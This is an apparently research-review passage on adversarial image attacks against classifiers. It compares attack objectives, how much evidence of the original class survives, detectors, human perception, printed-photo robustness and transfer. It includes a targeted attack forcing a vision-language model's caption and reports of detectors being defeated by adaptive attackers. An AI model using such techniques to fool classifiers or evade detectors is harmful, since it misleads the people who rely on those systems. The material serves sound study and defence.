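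With 1,000 classes, a attack targeted at the least likely class would therefore end with an NLOR of 1,000 and an OLNR of 2 if it could set the logits directly. An untargeted attack would end with the reverse. The ResNet-152 results tend in the same direction but are much less extreme, because changing a pixel affects many logits at once. Moving an image towards "airliner" probably raises the scores of other vehicles too, and as the second section explained, it pushes against the features that all dogs share. Husky can then fall below many unrelated classes even though the loss doesn't require it. In an untargeted attack, the shared features probably cause other breeds' scores to fall along with husky's, so the new label often ranked below second before the attack.

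The margin loss leaves the source class higher than any other loss does. When it is clipped at zero, it reaches its minimum once another class overtakes the source, so the attack has nothing left to optimize.

### What larger budgets change

The least-likely-class attack in the table often stopped before reaching its target. Its mean NLOR of 594 implies, by the calculation in the first section, that at most 59% of the images whose label changed reached the target class. Since the attack changed the label of only 88% of images, it reached the target for about half of all images at best. The OLNR of 90 therefore averages completed attacks with attacks that ran out of budget.

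The supplement repeats the test with larger budgets. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, the least-likely-class attack on ResNet-152 reaches an NLOR of 969 and an OLNR of 307. With a budget of 16 and 20 steps, it reaches 991 and 358. A mean NLOR of 991 means that at least 90% of the changed images ended up in one of the 100 classes that had ranked lowest. The Feature Disruptive Attack's OLNR also rises, from 380 to 686 and then 726, but its lead over the least-likely-class attack shrinks from a factor of four to a factor of two.

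The next table gives the OLNR for all five networks with a budget of 16 and 20 steps.

| Network | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Least likely class | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 466 | 636 | 926 |
| ResNet-152 | 452 | 358 | 726 |
| Inception-v3 | 755 | 439 | 817 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 706 | 553 | 758 |
| PNASNet | 597 | 645 | 771 |

The Feature Disruptive Attack lowers the source class most on all five networks, but the untargeted attack comes close on Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. On VGG-16 and PNASNet, the least-likely-class attack now lowers the source class more than the untargeted attack does. The original pattern, in which the targeted attack leaves the source class higher than the untargeted attack, therefore depends partly on the budget and the network.

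One comparison attack in the supplement weighs somewhat against the idea that output-level objectives as such are to blame. Ganeshan and colleagues changed the margin loss so that it also favoured the least likely class, but the objective still depended only on the logits. With a budget of 8, this attack reached an OLNR of 688 on Inception-ResNet-v2, against 709 for the Feature Disruptive Attack, and 663 against 720 on PNASNet. On ResNet-152 it was well behind, with 421 against 686.

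But this attack had a mean NLOR of only 42 on ResNet-152, so it can rarely have reached the least likely class. That could happen if the loss acts only on the source and target logits. In the toy case, suppose the attack lowers the husky logit by 6 and raises the airliner logit by 6. Husky is then last at 0 and airliner has risen to 3, but malamute is the top class because the attack did not lower its logit from 5.

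The comparison between the least-likely-class attack and the Feature Disruptive Attack is also affected by their different aims, since the first must reach a particular class and the second may end in any wrong class. The untargeted attack has the same freedom as the Feature Disruptive Attack, but on ResNet-152 at the smallest budget it scores much lower on NLOR (21 against 413) and modestly lower on OLNR (247 against 380). The Feature Disruptive Attack's new labels are about as remote as random ones, since a label drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes would have an expected NLOR of 501.

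If the attacked image's scores contained no information about the original object, the source class would land anywhere in the ranking, and its rank after the attack (OLNR) would average about 500 over many images. The Feature Disruptive Attack's mean OLNR on VGG-16 is 926, much closer to the bottom, so the scores must still depend on the original object. Someone who knew which attack had been used could look for the original class near the bottom. Beyond about 500, a higher OLNR therefore measures how strongly the attack suppressed the source class rather than how much information it removed.

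The published figures contain two errors. The supplement gives two NLOR values, 977 and 715, for the Feature Disruptive Attack on VGG-16 with a budget of 8. The 977 is also the value listed elsewhere for the least-likely-class attack. The 715 is probably correct, because it fits between the 433 at the smaller budget and the 771 at the larger one. In the main results table, the rows for two different networks are identical, and Ganeshan and colleagues did not correct this in the version published at the ICCV conference. Both networks were adversarially trained, so the duplication doesn't affect the results for ordinary models.

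### Demotion and the gravity of the mistake

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu ran a broader comparison in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. It isn't fully independent, since Babu also worked on the Feature Disruptive Attack, but it uses different measures and mostly different networks. They attacked 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 10 for the attacks that require a budget.

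Their first measure is the share of images for which the attack pushes the source class out of the top $K$. They computed it for seven values of $K$ from 1 to 100 and took the area under the resulting curve. An area of 0.71 means roughly that the attack pushed the source class out of the top $K$ for 71% of images, averaged over these values of $K$.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
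|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, iterative (PGD) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Least likely class, iterative | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Untargeted, one step | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool looks for the nearest class boundary and stops just beyond it. In nearly every case it swapped the top two classes, and it never pushed the source class below third place in any of the 10,000 images. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack also scored 0.02, even though Mopuri and colleagues had set it up to push the source class to the bottom. A larger step size improved its score but visibly distorted the images. These attacks have very high fooling rates but leave the original object almost as prominent in the network's scores as before.

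The untargeted iterative attack beats the least-likely-class attack on all four networks, by the widest margin on ResNet-152, where the areas are 0.71 and 0.43. Ganeshan and colleagues found the same order on that network at every budget. The two studies agree less well on the VGG networks. Mopuri and colleagues found that the untargeted attack did better on VGG-19, whereas the least-likely-class attack had the higher OLNR on VGG-16 with a budget of 8, 559 against 453.

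Differences between the measures could explain this. The area counts every image, including those whose label didn't change, and treats 101st place the same as last place. OLNR leaves out the unchanged images, and a few source classes that fall to the bottom can raise its mean considerably. The least-likely-class attack can therefore have the higher mean rank but the smaller area if it pushes some source classes very far down and leaves others near the top. The later paper *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks* (2022) borrows ranking measures from search engines and uses the output values as well as the ranks. Such measures usually give most weight to the top of the list, where a fall from 2nd to 20th place matters more than one from 400th to 500th.

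The two studies also draw different conclusions from similar attacks. Mopuri and colleagues write that iterative attacks remove most of the evidence for the original label, and they name the least-likely-class attack among the most disruptive. Ganeshan and colleagues emphasise how much of that evidence remains. They disagree partly because Mopuri and colleagues compare the least-likely-class attack with DeepFool, which removes much less, while Ganeshan and colleagues compare it with the Feature Disruptive Attack, which removes more.

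Mopuri and colleagues also measured how far the new label was from the old one in meaning. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and the Wu–Palmer similarity, which in its usual form is

$$\frac{2 \, d(c)}{d(a) + d(b)}$$

where $d$ is the depth of a concept in the tree and $c$ is the most specific category that contains both $a$ and $b$. They counted a changed label as a semantic mistake if the similarity was below 0.7. Their visual measure compares the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that the last layer uses for the two classes:

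$$\frac{w_a^\top w_b}{\|w_a\| \, \|w_b\|}$$

Here, a value below 0.1 counts as a visual mistake.

Among the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, the least-likely-class attack caused the most semantic mistakes, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack caused the fewest. This fits the high NLOR of least-likely-class attacks. However, about 95% of class pairs fall below each threshold for a semantic mistake, so a label drawn at random would nearly always count as one.

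A class that ranked near the top before an attack can still be far from the original class in meaning. DeepFool caused GoogLeNet to confuse brain coral with jackfruit, and the new label had ranked second before the attack (an NLOR of 2). The two classes have a semantic similarity of only 0.46, but both have a knobbly surface, and the network's weights for them are more alike than those for most pairs. An NLOR of 2 therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless mistake, although Mopuri and colleagues found that the top-ranked classes are usually similar in both meaning and appearance. For photographs of dogs, most attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image often replaced one breed with another.

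### Evidence from later networks

The networks in these studies are all convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, combines information from them through many layers, and summarizes the whole image in a separate list of features called the class token. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compares this token at each of the 12 layers of one such network before and after an attack, using 500 pairs of images.

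In the first three layers, the attacked and original tokens remained very similar. They drifted apart gradually over the next six and diverged sharply in the last three, where the attacked token became more like the target's. The features carried by direct connections between layers stayed closer to the original, even in the late layers. Islam and colleagues used a feature-level attack, which tried to match the final features of an image from another class, so their results don't directly test the claim about output-level attacks. But if an attack on late features leaves the early ones nearly unchanged, an attack on the scores alone may well do so too.

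Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study which features change. These networks rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set, many of which respond to something recognisable. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies one to a model that answers questions about images. The attack was output-level and raised the log-probability of a target class relative to the original class. It usually changed hundreds of units, and those that changed most had no obvious connection with the switch between classes, so the attack didn't simply turn off "dog" units and turn on "car" units. The test was brief and exploratory, and it didn't establish how active the original object's units remained.

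*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a related check on a vision transformer. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the network still misclassified most attacked images, so the autoencoder's units must capture much of what causes the mistake, even if a person can't easily interpret the change.

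In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the original description can survive a targeted attack on a vision-language model, which describes images in words. They altered 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL produce the caption "A coconut." Reading a word prediction from each layer, they found that "coconut" rose in the ranking of predicted words where the image features enter the language part of the model. This happened both for images whose descriptions mentioned a coconut and for those on which the attack failed. When the attack failed, the later layers then pushed the word below its rank for the unaltered photograph.

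These results need caution. Only 9 of the 200 images showed the effect the paper sets out to explain, in which the first stage of the attack succeeds but the description doesn't mention a coconut. For 153 others, the first stage failed by the researchers' own threshold. In a separate measurement, the target word's rank after "A" was exactly 3,488 for every image, attacked or not, which suggests that the measurement may not have depended on the image. A word at that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least 8.2 and the average loss over the three-part caption is at least 2.7. This contradicts the paper's statement that the attack drove the caption's training loss close to zero. The layer-by-layer measurements also track the target word, not the original object.

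Reading a class prediction from the middle layers tests what remains more directly than cosine distance does, because it shows whether the remaining features can still identify the object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) did this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* with a ResNet-152 adapted to small images. When an attack made the full network label a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly predicted "dog".

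They built a defence on this finding by combining predictions from several layers, and also trained the network on several resolutions of each image at once. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then attacked the complete system with a budget of 8, reducing its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The first attack was computed to fool only the final output, so it wasn't optimised to change the middle layers' predictions. Once those predictions helped determine the answer, an attacker could target them too. The system's other parts also affected its robustness, so these figures don't show how much of the evidence in the middle layers the stronger attack removed.

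## Do other systems, detectors and people notice the difference?

If the hidden features of an attacked photograph still represent a husky, another system that uses those features should still be able to recognise one. Developers often build such systems because reusing a network already trained on ImageNet takes less work than training a new one. Ganeshan and colleagues tested their claim on two such systems, one that writes captions and one that repaints photographs in the style of a painting.

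### Captions from a reused network

The captioner, Show and Tell, writes a sentence from the features of an Inception-v3 network. Its developers started with a version trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned its weights for 2 million steps while training the captioner. Ganeshan and colleagues computed their perturbations on the original Inception-v3 alone, in 10 steps with a budget of 8, and then gave the altered images to the captioner. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows which network the developers started from but can't access the finished system.

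Their main measure was CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced in *CIDEr* (2014). It compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same image. CIDEr breaks each sentence into sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to rare sequences. The rarity factor is $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of images in the collection and $n$ is the number whose human captions contain the sequence. In a collection of 1,000 images, a word that appears in the captions of every image gets $\ln 1 = 0$, and "husky" gets $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ if it appears in the captions of only 10 images.

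For sequences of length $n$, the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption's weights $g^n(c)$ and those of the $m$ human captions:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\| \, \|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The final score is the mean over the four lengths. Captioning papers usually report a rescaled version, so scores can exceed 100. A caption scores well if it uses the same distinctive words and phrases as the human captions.

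The table also includes SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned, and BLEU-1, which counts shared single words.

| Measure | Unaltered | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Least likely class | Feature Disruptive Attack | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 103.2 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| SPICE | 18.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| BLEU-1 | 71.6 | 57.0 | 55.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

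The last column gives the scores when the captioner receives white noise instead of a photograph. The captioner still writes a sentence, and the common words in it raise the BLEU-1 score. Measured from this baseline, the least-likely-class attack left 44% of the original CIDEr score, 50% of SPICE and 53% of BLEU-1. The Feature Disruptive Attack left 2%, 6% and 6%, respectively.

The captioner therefore gets far more information from an image after an output-level attack. That attack still more than halves the CIDEr score, even though the captioner never uses the class label. Targeting the least likely class does little more damage than an untargeted attack.

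An average CIDEr score of 47 could arise if nearly half of the captions were as good as before and the rest were useless, so it doesn't mean that about half of the information survived in each image.

Fine-tuning may also explain part of the gap between the attacks, because it changed the network's weights and output-level perturbations may lose more of their effect after such changes. This explanation does not apply to a second test, in which Ganeshan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the captioner. A large gap remained. Unaltered images scored 94.9 on CIDEr, compared with 31.7 under the untargeted output-level attack and 4.1 under the Feature Disruptive Attack.

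An attack that Chen and others designed for captioners, with an objective based on the captioner's scores for words, reduced CIDEr to 10.8 and BLEU-1 to 38.95, slightly lower than the BLEU-1 of 39.80 under the Feature Disruptive Attack. An output-level attack can therefore ruin captions almost as thoroughly as the Feature Disruptive Attack if its objective uses the captioner's own outputs. The advantage of the Feature Disruptive Attack is that it requires no information about the captioning task.

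### Repainting a photograph

The original style transfer method, by Gatys and others, uses a trained classifier's hidden features to represent both the content of a photograph and the style of a painting. When Ganeshan and colleagues applied it to altered photographs, the repainted pictures kept the content of the originals after an output-level attack but were badly damaged after the Feature Disruptive Attack.

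The Feature Disruptive Attack also spoiled pictures from a later method, by Johnson and others, which trains a network to repaint a photograph in a single pass. The usual output-level attacks need class scores, which this network doesn't produce. An attacker could still target the network's output with a different objective, such as making the repainted picture as different as possible from the original one.

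The evidence from style transfer is only qualitative. It consists of example pictures, with no score or count of how often each attack succeeded.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours in each layer

If an attack changes the label but the features in earlier layers still match the original object, a detector could look for the mismatch. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this by finding the training images whose features are closest to those of the new image at each layer. It usually finds 75 neighbours per layer and checks their classes.

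For each candidate class $j$, they count the neighbours across all layers that do not belong to it. This count is the nonconformity $\alpha(x, j)$. They then compare it with the set $A$ of counts for several hundred held-out images, each counted against its correct class:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The method predicts the class with the highest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that few ordinary images have as many neighbours from other classes as the input does.

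Suppose a network has four layers and receives a husky photograph that an attacker has altered to get the label "airliner".

| Layer | Husky neighbours | Airliner neighbours | Other neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0 | 37 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Total | 118 | 110 | 72 |

From the last layer alone, the image would look like an ordinary airliner. Over all four layers, the nonconformity is 190 for airliner and 182 for husky, so the method predicts husky. If only 15 of 750 held-out images have a nonconformity of 182 or more, the credibility is 2%, a sign that something is wrong.

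Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on three small datasets. The table shows the accuracy on attacked images, first for the ordinary network and then for the network with the neighbour search.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign attack | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Iterative sign attack | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
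| Carlini and Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The neighbour search usually recovers the correct class after Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was set to stop just past the class boundary. It rarely recovers it after the iterative sign attack, which Papernot and McDaniel suspect gives the image some characteristics of the wrong class. Both are output-level attacks, so how many neighbours still belong to the original class depends heavily on how far past the boundary the attack pushes the image.

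Most wrong predictions on attacked images had low credibility. For traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 for most attacked images, whereas the ordinary network often gave its wrong answers a probability above 0.9. But credibility ranks an image relative to ordinary images, so rejecting everything below 0.5 could also reject up to about half of the ordinary images.

### Measuring the distance to each class

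Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored neighbours with a summary of each class. At each layer, they compute the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in class $c$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around their class average. The score of an image with features $f(x)$ is

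$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of $4/4 = 1$. An image only 1 unit from the average on the second has a squared distance of $1/0.25 = 4$, so it is more unusual.

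The detector makes a tiny change to the image to raise the image's score, which separates ordinary and abnormal images more clearly. It then combines the scores from several layers, using weights learned from examples of ordinary and attacked images. An attacked image stands out if its features are unusual for every class, even if the closest class is the same wrong class at every layer. The detector doesn't check whether the closest class matches the predicted label.

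Lee and colleagues scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack used to train the detector | One-step sign attack | Iterative sign attack | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
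| One-step sign attack only | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The results table and later discussion show that the 95.8% is this ranking probability, but the paper's introduction describes it as the share of attacked images detected when 95% of ordinary images pass. The two measures can differ considerably.

Carlini and Wagner's attack was the easiest for the neighbour search to correct, but harder for the distance-based detector to spot than the sign attacks. This is probably because an attack that barely crosses the boundary moves the features only slightly, so their neighbours still belong to the original class and the features remain close to normal. With a stronger attack, more of the neighbours come from other classes, and the features may move into regions where ordinary images are rare.

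Leaving traces of the original object therefore makes an attack easier for some detectors to detect and harder for others. The same reasoning suggests that a distance-based detector could score images from the Feature Disruptive Attack as very unusual, because the attack strengthens activations that were weak on the unaltered image. Both detectors predate the attack, so these experiments don't test this.

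### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the detector of Lee and colleagues as a baseline, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026). But reading hidden features directly now takes a lot of storage, because modern networks easily have more than a million activations, according to *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025). Storing a million numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 5 terabytes, before any search for neighbours begins. A detector that reads hidden features also works with only one network, and *GraphRectify* (2026) tries to overcome this by transferring detectors between networks.

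Newer designs still look for disagreement between layers. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, first measured how a perturbation grows on its way through a network. If $d_k$ is the average squared change per activation at layer $k$, the growth from one layer to the next is approximately

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

The experiments compared attacks with harmless image changes across 12 combinations of dataset and network. Using a limit set from harmless changes, the growth was above the limit in 88% of attacked images but only 4% of harmlessly altered ones. In attacked images, the largest jump accounted for an average of 70% of the total growth. This fits the evidence in the previous section that some attacks leave the early layers nearly unchanged and have most of their effect in later layers.

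A detector can't measure this growth directly, because it doesn't have the unaltered image. Yun and colleagues instead train small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If the last layer's features match an airliner while an earlier layer's still match a husky, the reconstruction will be poor. A second test changes the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes unusually much compared with the features. The method needs no attacked images for training and no stored neighbours. Disturbing more layers, as the Feature Disruptive Attack does, wouldn't necessarily hide an attack from the first test, because the features of the disturbed layers may also be inconsistent with each other.

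Detectors can also work without hidden features. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 51 measurements of image properties such as edges and textures, so it doesn't depend on how much information about the original object remains in the network. Scores based on the classifier's outputs also take little compute, but *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that they may miss attacked images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

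Detectors' reported results are often excellent. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports accuracies and ranking probabilities typically between 0.98 and 0.99 on ImageNet across six attacks. However, attackers who take the detector into account have defeated many detectors, including every feature-distance detector tested in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026). Some newer evaluations, such as *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), therefore include such attackers.

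A detector can look better than it is if its false alarms aren't counted. One detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* seemed to flag every attacked image, but it also flagged 77% of ordinary images that hadn't been used to set its threshold. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% is high when attacks are rare. If 1 image in 1,000 has been attacked and a detector with that rate catches every attack, about 50 of every 51 alarms are false.

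### What people see

A budget of 16 allows each pixel value to change by about 6% of its range. The change may be visible as a faint texture on a plain background such as the sky, but it rarely affects what people think the picture shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants made relatively few mistakes when naming the object in a single image altered with this budget.

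The same researchers found that perturbations can still influence people slightly. In their first experiment, 38 participants saw each image for about 65 milliseconds and chose between its true class and the target class, such as dog and cat. The perturbation budget was 32, and the control images had the same perturbation turned upside down. Participants made more errors on the adversarial images, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But a perturbation this large may have caused the errors just by hiding important parts of the object.

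Three further experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with about 390 participants each and no time limit. In the most informative one, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, one altered towards a class such as cat and the other towards a different class such as truck. In some blocks of trials they chose which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck, even if the photograph showed an omelette. Someone who preferred the clearer or less distorted copy would not favour the correct one under both questions.

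Across all four budgets, participants chose the copy altered towards the named class 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With a budget of 2, they chose it 52% of the time. This effect was statistically reliable but small, with an average shift of about a fifth of the variation between participants (Cohen's d = 0.18). A neural network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to make the perturbations chose the same copy 85.3% of the time. If each choice were either determined by the perturbation or random, the perturbation would determine 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

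Earlier studies had used more visible changes and reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone (2019), included handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, and found that people could often guess the network's answer. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, people's agreement with the network fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter changes, which give people less to guess from, but a slight hint of colour or texture could still explain some of the effect they found.

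The perturbations came from an output-level attack, the iterative sign attack with a cross-entropy loss. Such an attack can therefore add something that people associate with the target class, not only noise that crosses a boundary. However, the attack had to work on the average scores of six networks and under random rotations, shifts and changes of size, which probably favours more general patterns than attacking one network would. The targets were also broad categories such as "dog" or "clock", not the least likely of 1,000 classes.

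A final experiment suggests that people respond partly to edges in the perturbation. It compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from vision transformers, using the same target class and a budget of 16. Participants chose the transformer version as the better example of the target class at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, often aligned with edges in the original photograph, and people were more likely to choose an image when its perturbation had stronger edges.

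## Do these perturbations survive a camera or a different model?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker computes the perturbed image on the target model and gives that model the exact pixel values. Someone who holds a printed picture up to a phone can't control the pixels that precisely, and someone without access to the model has to compute the image on a surrogate model. Kurakin and colleagues tested both situations in 2016. Of the three attacks they compared, the iterative least-likely-class attack was the most effective when the original model received the image files directly, but the least effective when the images were photographed or given to a different model.

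### Photographing a printed image

The other two attacks were the one-step and iterative untargeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues computed all three on Inception-v3. For each attack and budget, they printed the original and altered versions of 102 randomly chosen images on an office printer, then photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight under ordinary indoor lighting. Software straightened and cropped the photos, and Inception-v3 classified them again.

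The main measure is the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that photographing the images undoes. If an attack makes Inception-v3 mislabel $n$ images it had labeled correctly, and the model correctly labels the photographs of $m$ of them, the rate is $m/n$.

| Budget | One-step, untargeted | Iterative, untargeted | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
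| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

At a budget of 16, each rate is based on roughly 50 to 80 images, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. But the differences between the attacks are too large to be due to chance.

The next table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 at the same budget.

| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered images | Photographs of unaltered images |
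|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, untargeted | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

On the original files, the least-likely-class attack made the model misclassify almost every image. On photographs, it lowered accuracy by only 11 points, compared with 43 for the one-step attack. With a perturbation budget of 4, it lowered accuracy by one point.

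The camera may have caused some of the remaining mistakes, since it also causes errors on unaltered images. The figures include every wrong label, so they don't show how many photographs were still classified as the least likely class.

Printing only the most promising images helped the one-step attack but hurt both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment with images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a probability of at least 80% before printing. At a budget of 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the one-step attack, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the iterative untargeted attack and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments between pixels that photographing the print destroys.

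Tests with single digital changes support the same conclusion. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast leave a perturbation's pattern largely intact, while the other three remove or cover its fine detail.

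These attacks took no account of the camera, so the results don't limit what an attacker could achieve by planning for one.

### The same attacks on a second network

For their transfer experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained four similar networks. Two were copies of Inception-v3 with different random starting weights, the third was an Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was an Inception-v4. They used each network to perturb 1,000 images with a budget of 16, then tested the perturbed images on the other three.

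| Attack | Transfer rate | Transfer rate, top five | Error rate over all altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, untargeted | 47–59% | 36–51% | 45–55% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 30–46% | 10–18% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 9–15% | 4–8% | 27–35% |

The transfer rate is calculated only on images that the attack made the surrogate misclassify, and is the share of them that the second network also misclassified. The top-five version counts a mistake only if the correct class isn't among a network's five most probable classes. The last column includes every altered image. An ordinary Inception-v3 already misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images, so the least-likely-class attack added only about 5 to 13 points.

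An image can count toward any of these figures even if the second network doesn't assign it to the target class. The share of images that the second network assigned to the least likely class can't be higher than the transfer rate and was probably much lower.

Some iterative attacks now work better against an unknown model than the one-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues concluded were the best choice. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. When untargeted attacks were made on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16, the one-step attack had a fooling rate of 54.6% and the plain iterative attack 36.5%, which agrees with the earlier result. But adding momentum to the iterative attack raised its rate to 57.9%, and a method called reverse adversarial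 perturbation raised it to 87.8%. At each step, this method first adds the small change that would weaken the attack most, so the final image still works if the conditions change slightly.

### Why the least likely class transfers badly

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of one network, though they didn't test this. The photograph experiment partly supports the idea. The same network classified the images before and after printing, so the attacks can't have failed after printing because of a difference between two networks' class boundaries. The attacks must have depended on fine detail in the pixels.

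Zhao and colleagues compared ways of improving targeted transfer. Randomly resizing and padding the image at every step was enough to produce substantial transfer, while momentum alone or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. They think the random changes stop the attack from relying on details that matter only to the surrogate.

Another explanation is that the second network still recognises the original object. Li and colleagues gave this reason for their triplet loss, and later researchers call the problem the restoring effect. The top-five column in the table above fits this explanation well. When the least-likely-class attack pushed the correct class out of the surrogate's top five, the second network still placed that class in its own top five 92% to 96% of the time. The attack therefore left much of the evidence for the husky in the image.

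If this explanation is right, an image whose original label keeps a high score on the surrogate should be less likely to transfer. But a low score doesn't guarantee transfer. The least-likely-class attack left the correct class outside the surrogate's top five for 94% to 97% of images, compared with 40% to 55% for the one-step attack, yet it transferred much worse. The original label's score may predict transfer better among images altered by the same attack than between different attacks.

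The two explanations are compatible, because a perturbation that fits one network very closely can suppress "husky" there without removing what other networks use to recognise one. The distance to the target matters too. In the earlier toy example, husky leads malamute by 1 logit and airliner by 9. Suppose an attack raises the target by 12 logits relative to husky on the surrogate, and a third of this gain carries over to a second network with the same starting logits. That 4-logit gain puts malamute ahead of husky but leaves airliner 5 logits behind. The second network therefore still answers "husky" when the target is airliner, even though the same attack succeeded on the surrogate.

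### The case for feature-level objectives

Inkawhich and colleagues argued that an attack on hidden features should transfer better than one on the scores. Naseer and colleagues argued that targeted attacks transfer poorly because they rely on class boundaries, which vary between networks. The next table gives their targeted success rates for ten target classes with a budget of 16. For each target, the attacker altered 450 images from the other nine classes.

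| Attack | VGG19 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Feature Distribution Attack, one layer | 3.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Feature Distribution Attack, several layers | 6.0% | 42.0% | 32.1% |
| Earlier generator, trained on class scores | 17.8% | 44.8% | 68.6% |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | 48.3% | 61.8% | 79.0% |

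Copying one guide photograph rarely produced the target label on a second network. Modelling the features of a whole class worked much better, except when VGG19 was the surrogate. Trained generators worked best.

In a larger test by Naseer and colleagues, with 49,950 images per target, output-level attacks computed separately for each image transferred poorly to another model. The iterative sign attack, computed on ResNet-50, made that network predict the target class for 93.7% of images, but made DenseNet-121 do so for only 1.4%. Adding momentum and random resizing raised the DenseNet-121 rate to 15.5%, while their own generator reached 81.6%.

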